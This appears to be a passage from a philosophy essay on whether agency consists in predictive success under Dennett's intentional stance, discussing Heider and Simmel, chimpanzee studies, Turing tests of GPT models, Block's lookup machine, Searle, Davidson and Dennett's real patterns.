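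If they are right, babies can make successful predictions of the kind the objection describes. A baby can correctly expect the circle to go straight without any idea of what moves it. But this way of predicting fails when the creature being predicted is mistaken about its surroundings. Suppose a baby watched the scientist's magnet divert the ball to the right-hand chute. If the baby reasoned only from where the ball would actually land, she would expect the blob to go right, but it would go left. To predict this, she would need something like the idea of a false belief.

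The standard is therefore less specific to adults than step 2 implies. Babies already expect things to pursue goals efficiently. Adults also attribute beliefs and desires to them, and have many opinions about what is worth wanting.

### Seeing agents that are not there

Observers who apply this standard can over-attribute agency, by ascribing it to something that lacks it, or under-attribute it, by failing to recognise a real agent.

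The most famous demonstration of over-attribution is a film of about two and a half minutes, which Heider and Simmel made for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They photographed two cardboard triangles and a cardboard disc, moving them slightly between exposures. On screen, the shapes move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed the film to 34 women students and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living things, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a girl, who escapes with the smaller man while the bigger one smashes up his own house in a rage.

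The researchers told a second group of 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them called the big triangle aggressive or something similar. Because of the instructions, this is evidence that viewers agree about the triangle's character, but not that they see it as a person unprompted. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, though their stories varied much more.

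The film shows how readily people ascribe wants and fears, but it does not show that cardboard triangles pass Dennett's test, because none of these students had to predict anything. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) reviews a later experiment that separates the impression of agency from predictive success. Viewers watched arrows that moved at random but always pointed at a target, and the arrows seemed to hunt it as wolves hunt a sheep. A viewer who expected the arrows to close in on the target would have predicted their movements badly.

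Trying to predict something may make people more likely to credit it with a mind. In *Taking an “Intentional Stance” on Moral Psychology*, Theriault and Young describe a study by Adam Waytz and colleagues in which people watched videos of robots that did not look human. In one video, a robot cleared dishes from a table. The video stopped halfway, and viewers saw two possible endings, in which the robot put the dishes in a drawer or on the counter. The researchers paid some viewers for guessing the right ending, while others just watched. The paid viewers gave the robots higher ratings for having a mind of their own, intentions and emotions. Both groups saw the same robots, so the difference came from what the viewers were trying to do.

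Even an expert who knows a system's design well can over-attribute reasons to it. In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. According to Nate Silver's account, retold by Theriault and Young, Kasparov was winning the first game when a bug stopped the program from settling on a move. It picked one at random, and the result was a strange, suicidal move with a rook. Kasparov could not explain the move from what he knew about the program. Perhaps the machine was hiding its strength, or could see so far ahead that the move made sense. He later accused IBM of letting a grandmaster choose some of the moves. The story is second-hand, and nobody can be sure what Kasparov was thinking, but it illustrates how an observer who assumes that a player has reasons can mistake a malfunction for a deep plan.

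### Chimpanzees and the moving cube

Some other animals, like humans, seem to react to things as agents on little evidence. Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, tested six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. Each chimpanzee used a touchscreen to move through a virtual world and catch a virtual pig or boar, and received fruit for every catch. In the test trials, a competitor got in the way and the chimpanzee could not win.

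The researchers used four competitors to test whether a competitor's shape or its movement mattered more. Two looked like monkeys, and the others were a blue cube and a red pyramid. For each chimpanzee, one monkey and one shape travelled to the prey and took it. The other monkey and shape stood beside the prey, which fell over after five seconds. Each chimpanzee had 240 test trials, and the researchers recorded whether it reacted emotionally to the competitor on the screen, for example by coughing, spitting or banging on its image. Banging was by far the most common reaction.

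The chimpanzees reacted significantly more often to monkeys than to shapes (p = 0.004). Whether the competitor travelled made no significant difference (p = 0.06). Frustration at losing does not easily explain the more frequent reactions to monkeys, because the chimpanzees lost to all four competitors. In other trials, where the competitor left the prey alone and the chimpanzees were free to catch it, they also reacted 24 times to the monkeys but only twice to the shapes. Rapport Munro and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees, like humans, use animal features to identify agents and do not treat everything that moves by itself as one.

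The result for movement is less certain than the result for shape. A p-value of 0.06 from six chimpanzees is weak evidence that movement has no effect, and two of the six reacted significantly more to the competitors that travelled. The monkeys walked, whereas the shapes glided, and even the monkeys that stayed in place bobbed their heads, so the chimpanzees may have been responding partly to lifelike motion.

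Still, the study is awkward for anyone who thinks we recognise agents by how well the intentional stance predicts them. All four competitors followed a fixed script. The cube that took the prey went straight for it every time, so assuming "it wants the pig" would have predicted the cube's behaviour as well as the monkey's. If the chimpanzees did take the monkeys for agents, it was probably because of how the monkeys looked. Dennett could fairly reply that he was describing a test for agency, not the quick impressions that apes and people form. But then he cannot use those impressions as evidence that his test works.

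### Missing agents that are there

The habits that lead an observer to see an agent in a picture of a monkey could also lead her to miss an agent shaped like a cube.

Premack and Premack pointed out that if a thing must be rational before we ascribe intentions to it, there can be no irrational agents. They imagined little men who walk backwards to their destination, or who clean their glasses as they walk and don't look where they are going. These men don't pursue their goals in the most sensible way, but they are plainly agents. The babies in the control group of the 1995 experiment may have failed to recognise an agent because it didn't move sensibly. They watched a circle leap over nothing on its way to another circle, and afterwards seemed to have no expectations about it. A child who skipped across a room in the same way because she enjoyed it would still be an agent.

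Dennett can deal with mild cases because he lets us revise our assumption of rationality. Cases are harder when an observer doesn't know what a creature needs or notices. Someone watching a bat swerve around a garden at dusk may think its flight is aimless because she can't see or hear the insects it is chasing.

In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), the philosopher Cameron Buckner identified a subtler source of under-attribution and coined the word "anthropofabulation" for it. It is the habit of measuring animals against an exaggerated picture of human abilities. Suppose a chimpanzee leaves alone food that a stronger rival is facing. A sceptic may say that the chimpanzee is only reacting to the direction of the rival's head, while a human would think about what the rival can see. But people also work out what others can see from the direction of their heads and eyes, so using this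 cue should not count against the chimpanzee unless it also counts against humans.

Stich worried that we compare other creatures with ourselves, while Buckner argues that we often compare them with idealised humans who are cleverer than any real person. Giving real people the same task under the same conditions is a fairly simple remedy for this second mistake.

### The Turing test

In the Turing test, adult humans are both the judges and the standard. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator often gets it wrong. The test is about thinking, so passing it would not directly show that a machine is an agent, but it is a good way to measure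 how reliably adults judge from behaviour alone.

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a test with about 500 people. After five minutes of conversation, interrogators judged the language model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and ELIZA, a chat program from the 1960s, 22% of the time. They judged real humans to be human only 67% of the time. The reasons they gave had more to do with style and personality than with intelligence.

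A year later, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the same researchers used Turing's original arrangement, in which each interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time. They told the model GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew a lot about internet culture and used slang. Interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, but only 36% of the time when it didn't have these instructions.

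OpenAI has since released much more capable models, but this comparison does not depend on the model's capability. GPT-4.5 had the same network and training in both conditions, yet a short description of a character was enough to double its score. If agency depends on what a system can do, and not on the part it is playing, a judge who changes her verdict because of the slang is not detecting agency.

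Dennett had a good answer to this in *Can Machines Think?* (1984), where he defended Turing's test as extremely demanding, as long as the interrogators are free to ask probing questions. Five minutes of small talk hardly meets this condition, and it falls far short of the reliable and voluminous prediction he required of an intentional system. So the results count against casual adult judgement, but they don't show how a machine would do under months of hard questioning.

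*The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) proposes an evolutionary reason why people respond to chatbots as if they were agents. For our ancestors, missing a predator could be fatal, while a false alarm did little harm, so evolution favoured people who saw too many agents over people who saw too few. In their time, fluent, responsive conversation also came only from living bodies. Macrine argues that our brains still treat such conversation as a sign of an agent, even when we know we are talking to a program. This would explain why someone might apologise to a coding assistant for unclear instructions while agreeing that it has no feelings to hurt.

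The hypothesis makes the testable prediction that people's reactions should depend on how closely a system imitates a living speaker, not on what they believe about the system. But Macrine offers a theory without a new experiment. She also assumes that language models do not generate goals of their own. Someone who doubts this could accept her account of why people react as they do and still ask whether those reactions are mistaken.

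### Fallible judges

Laypeople often have no better way to predict a machine than to treat it as an agent. Someone who shares a kitchen with a robot cannot read its code, and reading it would probably not help her much. If she assumes the robot is trying to put the dishes away, she will know where to stand and when to move her hand. She needs no view on whether it really wants anything, as long as she knows it is a robot. This is a good defence of the policy claim, that treating a thing as an agent is a useful way to predict it, but not of the constitution claim.

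Our reliance on people to detect agency does not show that agency is unreal. A tennis umpire may wrongly call a ball out, and two umpires may disagree, but the ball still landed either in or out. Similarly, Stich's worries about likeness and Buckner's about flattery give us reasons to distrust particular verdicts, but they do not show that there is no fact about whether something is an agent. Replacing the human judge with a formula would not solve the whole problem, because whoever wrote the formula would have to decide beforehand which goals to look for.

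The comparison with tennis poses some difficulty for prediction-based accounts. Umpires can make mistakes because their calls do not determine where the ball landed. If being an agent meant only that adults find it natural to treat a thing as one, Heider and Simmel's students could not have been wrong about the triangles. Dennett avoids this result because his criterion is whether the predictions would keep coming true, whatever anyone's first impression. On his view, the students were wrong because the story of the bully and the lovers would soon have stopped yielding good predictions. Objectors think they were wrong because the shapes were pieces of cardboard that two experimenters were pushing around on a sheet of glass.

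## The same behaviour from different causes

Heider and Simmel's triangles are not a counterexample to Dennett's account, because they would soon fail his test. To support the strong form of step 3, objectors need something that keeps passing the test but lacks the powers that agency requires. Nobody has found an uncontroversial real example, so philosophers have invented hypothetical ones.

### A machine that looks up its replies

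In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold an hour's conversation about anything yet has "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he meant having thought or reason. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block first made this view as strong as he could. He knew that people are poor judges of machines, because ELIZA had fooled so many of them, so he supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone had defined a "sensible" reply without relying on judges. He also chose the word "capacity" because a paralysed person, or a clever one who plays dumb, may never say anything sensible but still has the capacity to. Doubts about the adult-human standard don't affect his example, because he grants that the machine's replies are sensible.

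The programmers start by listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When she answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one at random and types its fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up. In a tidier version, the programmers store a tree with one reply to each thing the interrogator could say at each point.

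The machine talks as Aunt Bertha might, and would have done so whatever the interrogator had asked. But Aunt Bertha thinks about the question, while the machine only finds its place in a list. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it beforehand.

A two-way radio also gives sensible replies if a sensible person is at the other end. But that person has to hear the questions, so the radio has no capacity to answer them by itself. Block's programmers finish their work before the interrogator sits down, so the capacity to reply is the machine's own. On the view Block was attacking, the machine must therefore count as intelligent.

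Block argued that he was not giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning, because people already accept that a performance can be misleading. Suppose Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and copies each one's moves against the other. Someone who predicts that Jones will play brilliantly will be right, but will change her mind about his talent when she learns his method.

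Jones and the machine both echo other people's intelligence, but Block thought the machine's basic defect was that looking things up is too elementary a process to count as intelligent. He would have called the same table unintelligent even if it had arisen by cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo. He could not say exactly what richer process thought requires, but he suggested that it might involve applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He also denied that all thinkers must work as humans do. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he argued, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

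Block extended the example from a machine that only types to a robot. A thinker's senses could work in small, separate steps. Martian eyes might send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots, and there are only finitely many such series of a given length. So programmers could in principle list a sensible movement for every possible history of sights and sounds. The robot would go to the fridge when it was low on milk at breakfast, and the intentional strategy would predict this as well as it does for a person. Nobody could find the right entry by reading through the table, so the strategy would also give predictions that were not practically available in any other way, which was Dennett's reason for treating people differently from lecterns.

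### How large the table would be

The obvious reply is that nothing of the kind could exist. Suppose the interrogator's keyboard has 30 symbols and her first message is 100 characters long. There are 30 possibilities for each character, so the number of possible messages is

30^100 ≈ 5 × 10^147

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole reply, the programmers would need about 5 × 10^67 universes to cover every possible opening message. If she then sends a second message of the same length, there are about 2.7 × 10^295 possible pairs of messages.

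Nearly all of these messages are gibberish, and the machine could give "Sorry?" as its answer to all of them. Block's estimate leaves gibberish out. He started from a published figure of 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, guessed that 10^15 of them make sense, and assumed that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That gives 10^1500 conversations. The tree needs fewer entries because only the interrogator's sentences make it branch. If half the sentences are hers, it has about 10^750 complete branches.

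On the same assumptions, a machine that had to answer only one sentence would need 10^15 replies. At 100 bytes each, they would take up 100 million gigabytes, which the largest data centres could hold. But to answer a second sentence too, it would need about 10^30 replies, far more than anyone could store.

Block answered that a definition must also hold for cases that are possible but not actual. Suppose every animal with a heart also has kidneys. Defining "having a heart" as "having kidneys" would pick out the right animals, but the definition would be wrong because an animal could have one without the other. Likewise, if intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly, then any machine with that capacity must be intelligent, even one too large to build.

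After hearing an early version of Block's paper in 1978, Dennett proposed an amendment: intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step of a task multiplies the work. Block replied that this puts a condition on what happens inside the machine, which is what he had been arguing for. He also thought the amendment unclear. If a system must avoid the explosion altogether, human beings may not qualify, since our brains may only postpone it for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some smaller relative of the table might qualify too. For example, programmers could combine a modest tree with ELIZA's tricks and aim to match an ordinary person who gets bored and loses track of the conversation.

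The size of the table helps Dennett in one way. No table in our universe could be large enough to sustain a long and varied conversation, so a system that sustains one must be working out at least some of its replies. But this argument treats good conversation as evidence of a suitable process inside the system, so it supports only the evidence claim. On the constitution claim, Block's robot would still be an agent.

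### Accepting strange thinkers

Some defenders of interpretation-based accounts accept this result. In *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, Cameron (2013) argues that anything we can interpret as having thoughts has them. She refuses to dismiss Block's machine as physically impossible, because she holds that the concept of thought implies nothing about how thinkers work inside, and that making it depend on physics in this one case would be arbitrary. She accepts that the machine thinks and argues that our contrary intuition is unreliable. For instance, a strong sense that the machine could not exist may interfere with our reaction to it. Few people can picture a tree with 10^750 branches, so they probably picture something like a filing cabinet, which obviously doesn't think.

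Hanoch Ben-Yami, whose reply Cameron discusses, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but denies that its inner processes are the reason. He compares it to Christian in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who has no gift for poetry and woos Roxane with lines that Cyrano whispers to him. The machine likewise has no independent ability to answer questions. If the programmers had entered silly answers, it could not have corrected them.

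Ben-Yami's reply is hard to apply to the table that came about by accident, because nobody wrote its lines. People, too, would talk nonsense if their brains were wired differently. To explain why a person's ability is her own while the machine's is not, Ben-Yami would probably have to mention how each arrives at an answer, and so return to inner processes.

### The Martian marionette

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke gave a similar example in *Sense and Content* (1983). He imagined a human body with no brain. Radio links connect its nerves to a computer on Mars, and Martians have given the computer an enormous list of conditionals that specify what a typical human would do, given any past history and present stimulation. The Body, as Peacocke called it, behaves as a human would in all circumstances. He held that it "is just a Martian marionette" and has no beliefs or desires.

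The word "marionette" is a little misleading, because the Martians did all their work in advance, like Block's programmers, and nobody controls the Body while it acts. The computer's distance from the Body doesn't matter much. Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, suggests shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting it in the Body's skull, which he thinks should make no difference to our opinion of the Body's mental life. He also finds Peacocke's verdict debatable.

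According to Cameron, Peacocke denied that the Body is an agent because it and its computer have no states that relate to one another in the way we ordinarily think beliefs, experiences, memories and intentions do. When a woman goes to the fridge for milk, her memory of shopping yesterday supports her belief that there is some there. This belief combines with her desire for milk, and would combine differently with a desire to clean the fridge. In the Body, a conditional maps the whole history and the present stimulation to a movement. If Peacocke is right, being an agent requires an inner organisation like the woman's. This tells us more than Block's example, which only identifies one process that is too simple.

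If a living Martian instead watched through the Body's eyes from Mars and decided on every step, there would certainly be an agent, but it would be the Martian rather than the Body. Someone on Earth who said that the Body wanted milk would predict its movements correctly but be wrong about both who had the desire and what it was. The Martian might hate milk and only want to see whether she could fool the shopkeeper.

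Byrne shows why anyone who explains thought by what an ideal interpreter would say will find it awkward to rule out such puppets by requiring that an agent not be controlled by another thinking being. The interpreter would have to know whether the Martians think before deciding about the Body, but the Martians might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians. She would do better to look for a fact she can establish without first knowing who thinks, such as whether there is a brain in the Body's head, which would again mean looking inside.

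### Searle and the powers of the brain

The phrase "causal powers" is common in this debate largely because of John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in Chinese characters, which he cannot read, and the book tells him which characters to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand Chinese.

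Searle's rulebook can be as sophisticated as any program, not just a table of stored replies, so his conclusion is much broader than Block's. Searle thought that no system understands anything merely because it runs the right program. Block disagreed, and thought that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, while others lack intelligence because the causal relations among their states do not match the relations among ours. So an objector can use Block's machine without accepting Searle's view of computers.

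One reply to Searle was that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. Another reply was that a program could copy the firing pattern of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man producing the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He argued that a program can reproduce the form of what the brain does without its causal powers, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anything wet. He did not claim that only brains could have these powers, and thought it an empirical question whether Martians with a different chemistry had them.

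The rainstorm comparison works only if agency is like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce. But a computer that simulates someone adding up a bill does add up the bill, one that simulates a chess player can win a real game, and a robot that runs a program for fetching milk does bring the milk. Whether the robot is also an agent depends on whether agency is a matter of what a thing does, like a car's speed, or of its internal makeup, like being gold. The intuition from Searle's Chinese room is about understanding a language, which a mouse doesn't need in order to pursue cheese.

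Searle also left the brain's powers rather mysterious, since he identified them mainly by what they produce. He accepted that we would naturally credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, until we had some reason not to, such as learning that it was only running a program. Someone who doesn't share his intuition about the Chinese room will want to know which power the robot lacks and how anyone could detect its absence.

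### Two reasons and one action

Objectors can also argue from beings that everyone accepts as agents. *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, contains an example they can use, though he did not write it as an attack on prediction. Suppose a woman on a train gives up her seat to an old man. She wants to help him, and she also wants to get away from a passenger who is shouting into his phone. Both are reasons to stand up, but perhaps she stood only because of the noise and would have kept her seat if the carriage had been quiet.

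Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason. The reason explains the action only if "the agent performed the action because he had the reason", and Davidson argued that this "because" is causal. If a woman wants both to escape the noise and to help, but only the wish to escape the noise caused her to stand up, then only that wish explains why she did.

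Many philosophers had thought that reasons could not cause actions. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, describes a consensus before 1963 that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not mention a cause of his kneeling. One common argument was that a cause must be distinct from its effect, while a decision to kneel is connected with kneeling by its meaning. Davidson replied that such connections hold between descriptions, not events. For example, "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true because of its wording, but something still caused the fire.

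A woman on a train might give up her seat because she wants to help another passenger or because she wants to get away from a noisy one. We would predict that she stands up in either case, so seeing her do it doesn't show which wish she has. Her later behaviour might show this. For example, if she only wanted to escape the noise, she may sit down again when the noisy passenger gets off just as she rises. Experimenters can vary circumstances in the same way to test which of two goals a trained system might be pursuing. In real life, the woman will often reach her stop before anything happens that would distinguish the two wishes, but she still had a reason for standing up.

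### The climber who lets go

Davidson later saw that having the right mental cause is not enough to make a movement an intentional action. In his 1973 example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His desire and belief fit what happened and caused it, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Unlike the movement of a man whom a stranger shoves into a chair, the climber's movement came from his own wish, but it was still not something he did.

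Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the climber with a nephew who is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew performs actions, such as driving, and luck then brings about what he wanted, whereas the climber performs no action in letting go.

One proposed solution requires a movement to be sensitive to the content of the intention behind it. The climber's nerves would have loosened his grip in much the same way if he had been planning to let go a minute later. When someone lets go on purpose, the details of the movement depend on the details of the plan.

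In 1979, Peacocke described a case that seems to meet this condition. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from her brain and then stimulates her nerves so that her body does exactly what she intended. Peacocke denied that the movement was the patient's own action, because an agent must originate what she does. But John Bishop imagined an assistant who just holds together the wires connecting a patient's nerves. Her intention again reaches her muscles only because of what someone else does, yet she seems to be moving her own arm.

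Bishop thought that feedback explained the difference. When the assistant holds the wires, information about the arm's position returns to the patient's brain, so she can guide the movement. In Peacocke's example, any such information goes to the neurophysiologist. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that the neurophysiologist could also pass the information to the patient. That would meet Bishop's condition without changing anything else about the case.

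Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right kind of causation is. Others have kept trying, but the question remains open. This leaves a gap in the standard causal theory of action, and in any objection to prediction-based accounts that says agents must be able to act through the right kind of cause. But people can tell that the climber's hands slipped without being able to define acting on purpose.

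### Whether there is an agent, and whether it acted

If Block and Peacocke are right, something can pass Dennett's test without there being an agent. The climber is an agent throughout, so his case shows only that a movement can fit an agent's beliefs and desires, and even result from them, without being something the agent did.

Almost everyone agrees about the climber, and a defender of Dennett can agree too. As with Josephine's vase, what happens next will often reveal the accident, because a man who has let go by mistake will probably grab at the rope. The behaviour of Block's robot will never give it away, because by stipulation it would do whatever a person would do in every situation. But the robot is a much more controversial case. So the cases that nearly everyone accepts do not refute Dennett's criterion, and the robot refutes it only if we accept a judgement that Cameron rejects.

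Davidson's cases can still give objectors an argument about the robot that doesn't rest on intuition alone. Suppose that acting on a desire requires the desire to cause the movement in the right way. When the robot goes to the fridge, its current place in the tree causes its legs to move. If that place is the robot's desire for milk, it must also be its belief about the fridge, its memory of breakfast and everything else in its mind, because nothing else in the machine could be any of these. The robot would then have no separate desire that could combine with one belief today and another tomorrow. If acting requires such a desire, the robot never acts, and so it is not an agent.

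### Reasons without causes

The argument about the robot fails if reasons are not causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions some philosophers who think we explain an action by showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible to her. It also mentions others who think the intention behind an action concerns its purpose, which cannot be reduced to guidance by causes. On such views, Gilbert's decision to propose explains his kneeling because it shows what the kneeling was for.

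Most philosophers of action prefer the causal view, partly because of Davidson's point that a person can have two reasons for an action and act on only one of them. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that this point is less decisive than it looks. To explain why the woman on the train acted on one wish and not the other, a causalist has to say that the wish to escape the noise moved her more strongly. But anti-causalists can also say that some reasons are stronger than others, so the dispute depends on which side can better explain what this strength is.

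On their account, the climber would not have shaken his glove free if it had caught on the rope, because he was not aiming at anything when his hands loosened. Someone who meant to drop the other man would have tried again. This distinguishes the two men by what each was trying to do, without mentioning what caused his fingers to open.

If the anti-causalists are right, a defender of Dennett can say that we understand an agent once we have made sense of its behaviour, and that step 4 is mistaken about where agency lies. But often more than one reason makes sense of the same behaviour. Kindness and irritation both make sense of the woman's giving up her seat, and anti-causalists agree that only one of them was her reason. If they settle on irritation by saying that she would have kept her seat in a quiet carriage, a causalist will ask what makes this true. The natural answer is something about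 the woman herself, which an objector could then call a causal power.

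## When the description as an agent predicts best: Dennett's patterns and the Bayesian test

A defender of Dennett can leave open whether reasons are causes and argue that we should compare descriptions of a thing by how well they predict it, and that for some things the description as an agent predicts best. Newton's laws give us an easier way to predict where a stone will land, and asking what the stone wants adds nothing. But to predict whether a friend will come to dinner, we have no better method than to think about what the friend wants and believes. On this defence, a thing is an agent if treating it as one improves our predictions enough over the alternatives. Dennett used a simple version of this idea to rule out the lectern. He later made it more precise, and other researchers have turned it into formulas.

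### The Martian and the dinner guest

It seems that a physical description could always predict behaviour better than a description as an agent. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles, without needing to think of anyone as believing or wanting anything. If they can predict perfectly without attributing beliefs to people, beliefs may seem to be only a shortcut for creatures who can't do the calculations.

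Dennett answered with a story in which a Martian and a human both overhear a woman on the phone to her husband. He is coming home early and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to buy some wine on the way. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside the house and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only after an immense calculation about the husband, the traffic and the wine shop. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, because the human had so little information.

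In another of Dennett's examples, the Martian predicts exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials, and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he orders 500 shares. But the broker could have used a different finger or different words, and the market would have reacted the same way. Dennett argued that if the Martian doesn't notice this, he has missed a real pattern, even though all his predictions are correct.

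Critics of prediction-based accounts of agency can accept both Dennett's point about patterns and the Bayesian test. Talk of beliefs and desires does capture regularities that a list of particle movements leaves out. But saying that being an agent consists in fitting such a regularity is a further claim.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used six pictures to explain what makes a pattern real. Each picture had ten rows of ninety dots. His program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones in each row, starting with black, which produced five black bars. It also added random errors, from very few in one picture to so many in another that the bars disappeared.

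Someone who wants to send one of these pictures to a friend can always list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. For the cleanest picture, she can send a much shorter message: ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots. For the worst picture, the list of exceptions would be so long that she would save nothing. Dennett defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

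The last part of the definition makes patterns objective. If we turned the dots into a string of letters and digits, most people would no longer notice any bars, but a short description of the data would still exist. Dennett also proposed testing a pattern by whether people can make money betting on it. People who predict their neighbours' behaviour from the neighbours' beliefs and desires would do well. He remarked that people have got rich by selling the patterns of astrology, but never by betting on them.

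His most striking example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick, and all other cells will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole future of the grid without error, just as the Martian can predict people.

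But some groups of cells behave like objects. For example, a group of five called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. With enough gliders and other parts, one could build a computer that plays chess against itself. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a machine of roughly this kind would need about 10^13 cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide if each cell were a millimetre across. An observer who knows the machine is a chess computer can predict its next move by working out the best one. Otherwise she would have to calculate the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Her shortcut is riskier than the full calculation, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine.

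Nothing in the Game of Life is hidden, so this observer could know every cause of the computer's behaviour and still gain by treating it as a chess player. This counts against the claim in *Grokking the Intentional Stance* that a system more or less stops looking like an agent to someone who understands its workings perfectly.

### Where the pattern comes from

The program that made Dennett's six pictures started with perfect bars and then spoiled them. He made another set by nearly the opposite method, scattering black dots most densely around five centres. He then repeatedly picked a random vertical group of three dots and gave all three the colour of the majority. This sharpened the blurry clusters into bars, although the method had not started with perfect bars.

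The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain match them, the way perfect bars underlie the first set of pictures. Dennett thought that brains might be more like the second set, where the order emerges from many small events. He agreed that a careful observer could tell the two sets apart, because the edges of the bars are sometimes slightly out of place in the second. But she may reasonably ignore the difference and describe both as bars.

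The two sets of pictures illustrate step 3 of the objection, that systems with very different causal powers can all pass the same test. Dennett accepts this but denies that the difference must matter to someone classifying pictures by their patterns. Objectors will say that asking whether something is an agent is more like asking how a picture came about than asking whether it has bars.

In a footnote, Dennett claimed that the intentional stance reveals causal powers. He asked readers to compare how many people a "Free Lunch" sign would draw into a restaurant in New York and in Tokyo. The sign works by making people believe that lunch is free, which it does more reliably in New York. Changing its colour would matter less than changing what it means to passers-by. Dennett concluded that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has "ipso facto discovered a causal power".

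This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that beliefs cannot be causes unless we can find them in the brain. But the evidence for the sign's power comes from comparing what happens when the sign or the crowd is different. Correct predictions alone would not provide that evidence, as the barometer example shows. The power in Dennett's example is also a tendency of people to behave in a certain way, and Step 4 is about whatever underlies such tendencies.

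### Two interpretations of Ella

The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to work harder for each prediction. Both could get rich, and Dennett saw no reason to say that only one of their patterns is real.

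Disagreements about people can be more serious. Suppose Jones and Brown each have an interpretation of a woman called Ella that predicts her behaviour well over the years. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett argued that even if Brown turns out to be right, his interpretation need not be better overall, because Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong. There may be no deeper fact about which beliefs and desires were really Ella's.

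Dennett conceded that a close enough look at Ella beforehand might have shown that Brown was right about this. But someone who looks that closely is no longer taking the intentional stance. Objectors can reasonably see this as a large concession, because it means that facts about Ella determine what she will do, and neither man can see those facts from the intentional stance.

On Dennett's account, whether a pattern is real and how much it shortens the description are objective. The observer chooses among real patterns according to how much error and effort she will accept. McAllister, a philosopher of science, raised a similar problem about experiments. Data contain many patterns, so scientists need a way to tell which are evidence of anything in the world.

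Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short computer program should be able to interpret it that way. In the Game of Life, for example, a short key might be enough to translate streams of gliders into chess moves. If the key had to be as long as the record of the game, we would suspect that the chess came from the key rather than the cells.

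Jones and Brown both treat Ella as an agent, so their disagreement does not cast doubt on whether she is one. A prediction-based account has more difficulty with a system that can be described well either as an agent or as a mere mechanism. To compare the two descriptions, we need a way to score them.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description. A device description gives the rule that maps a system's inputs to its outputs, without mentioning a goal. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually does what best serves that goal.

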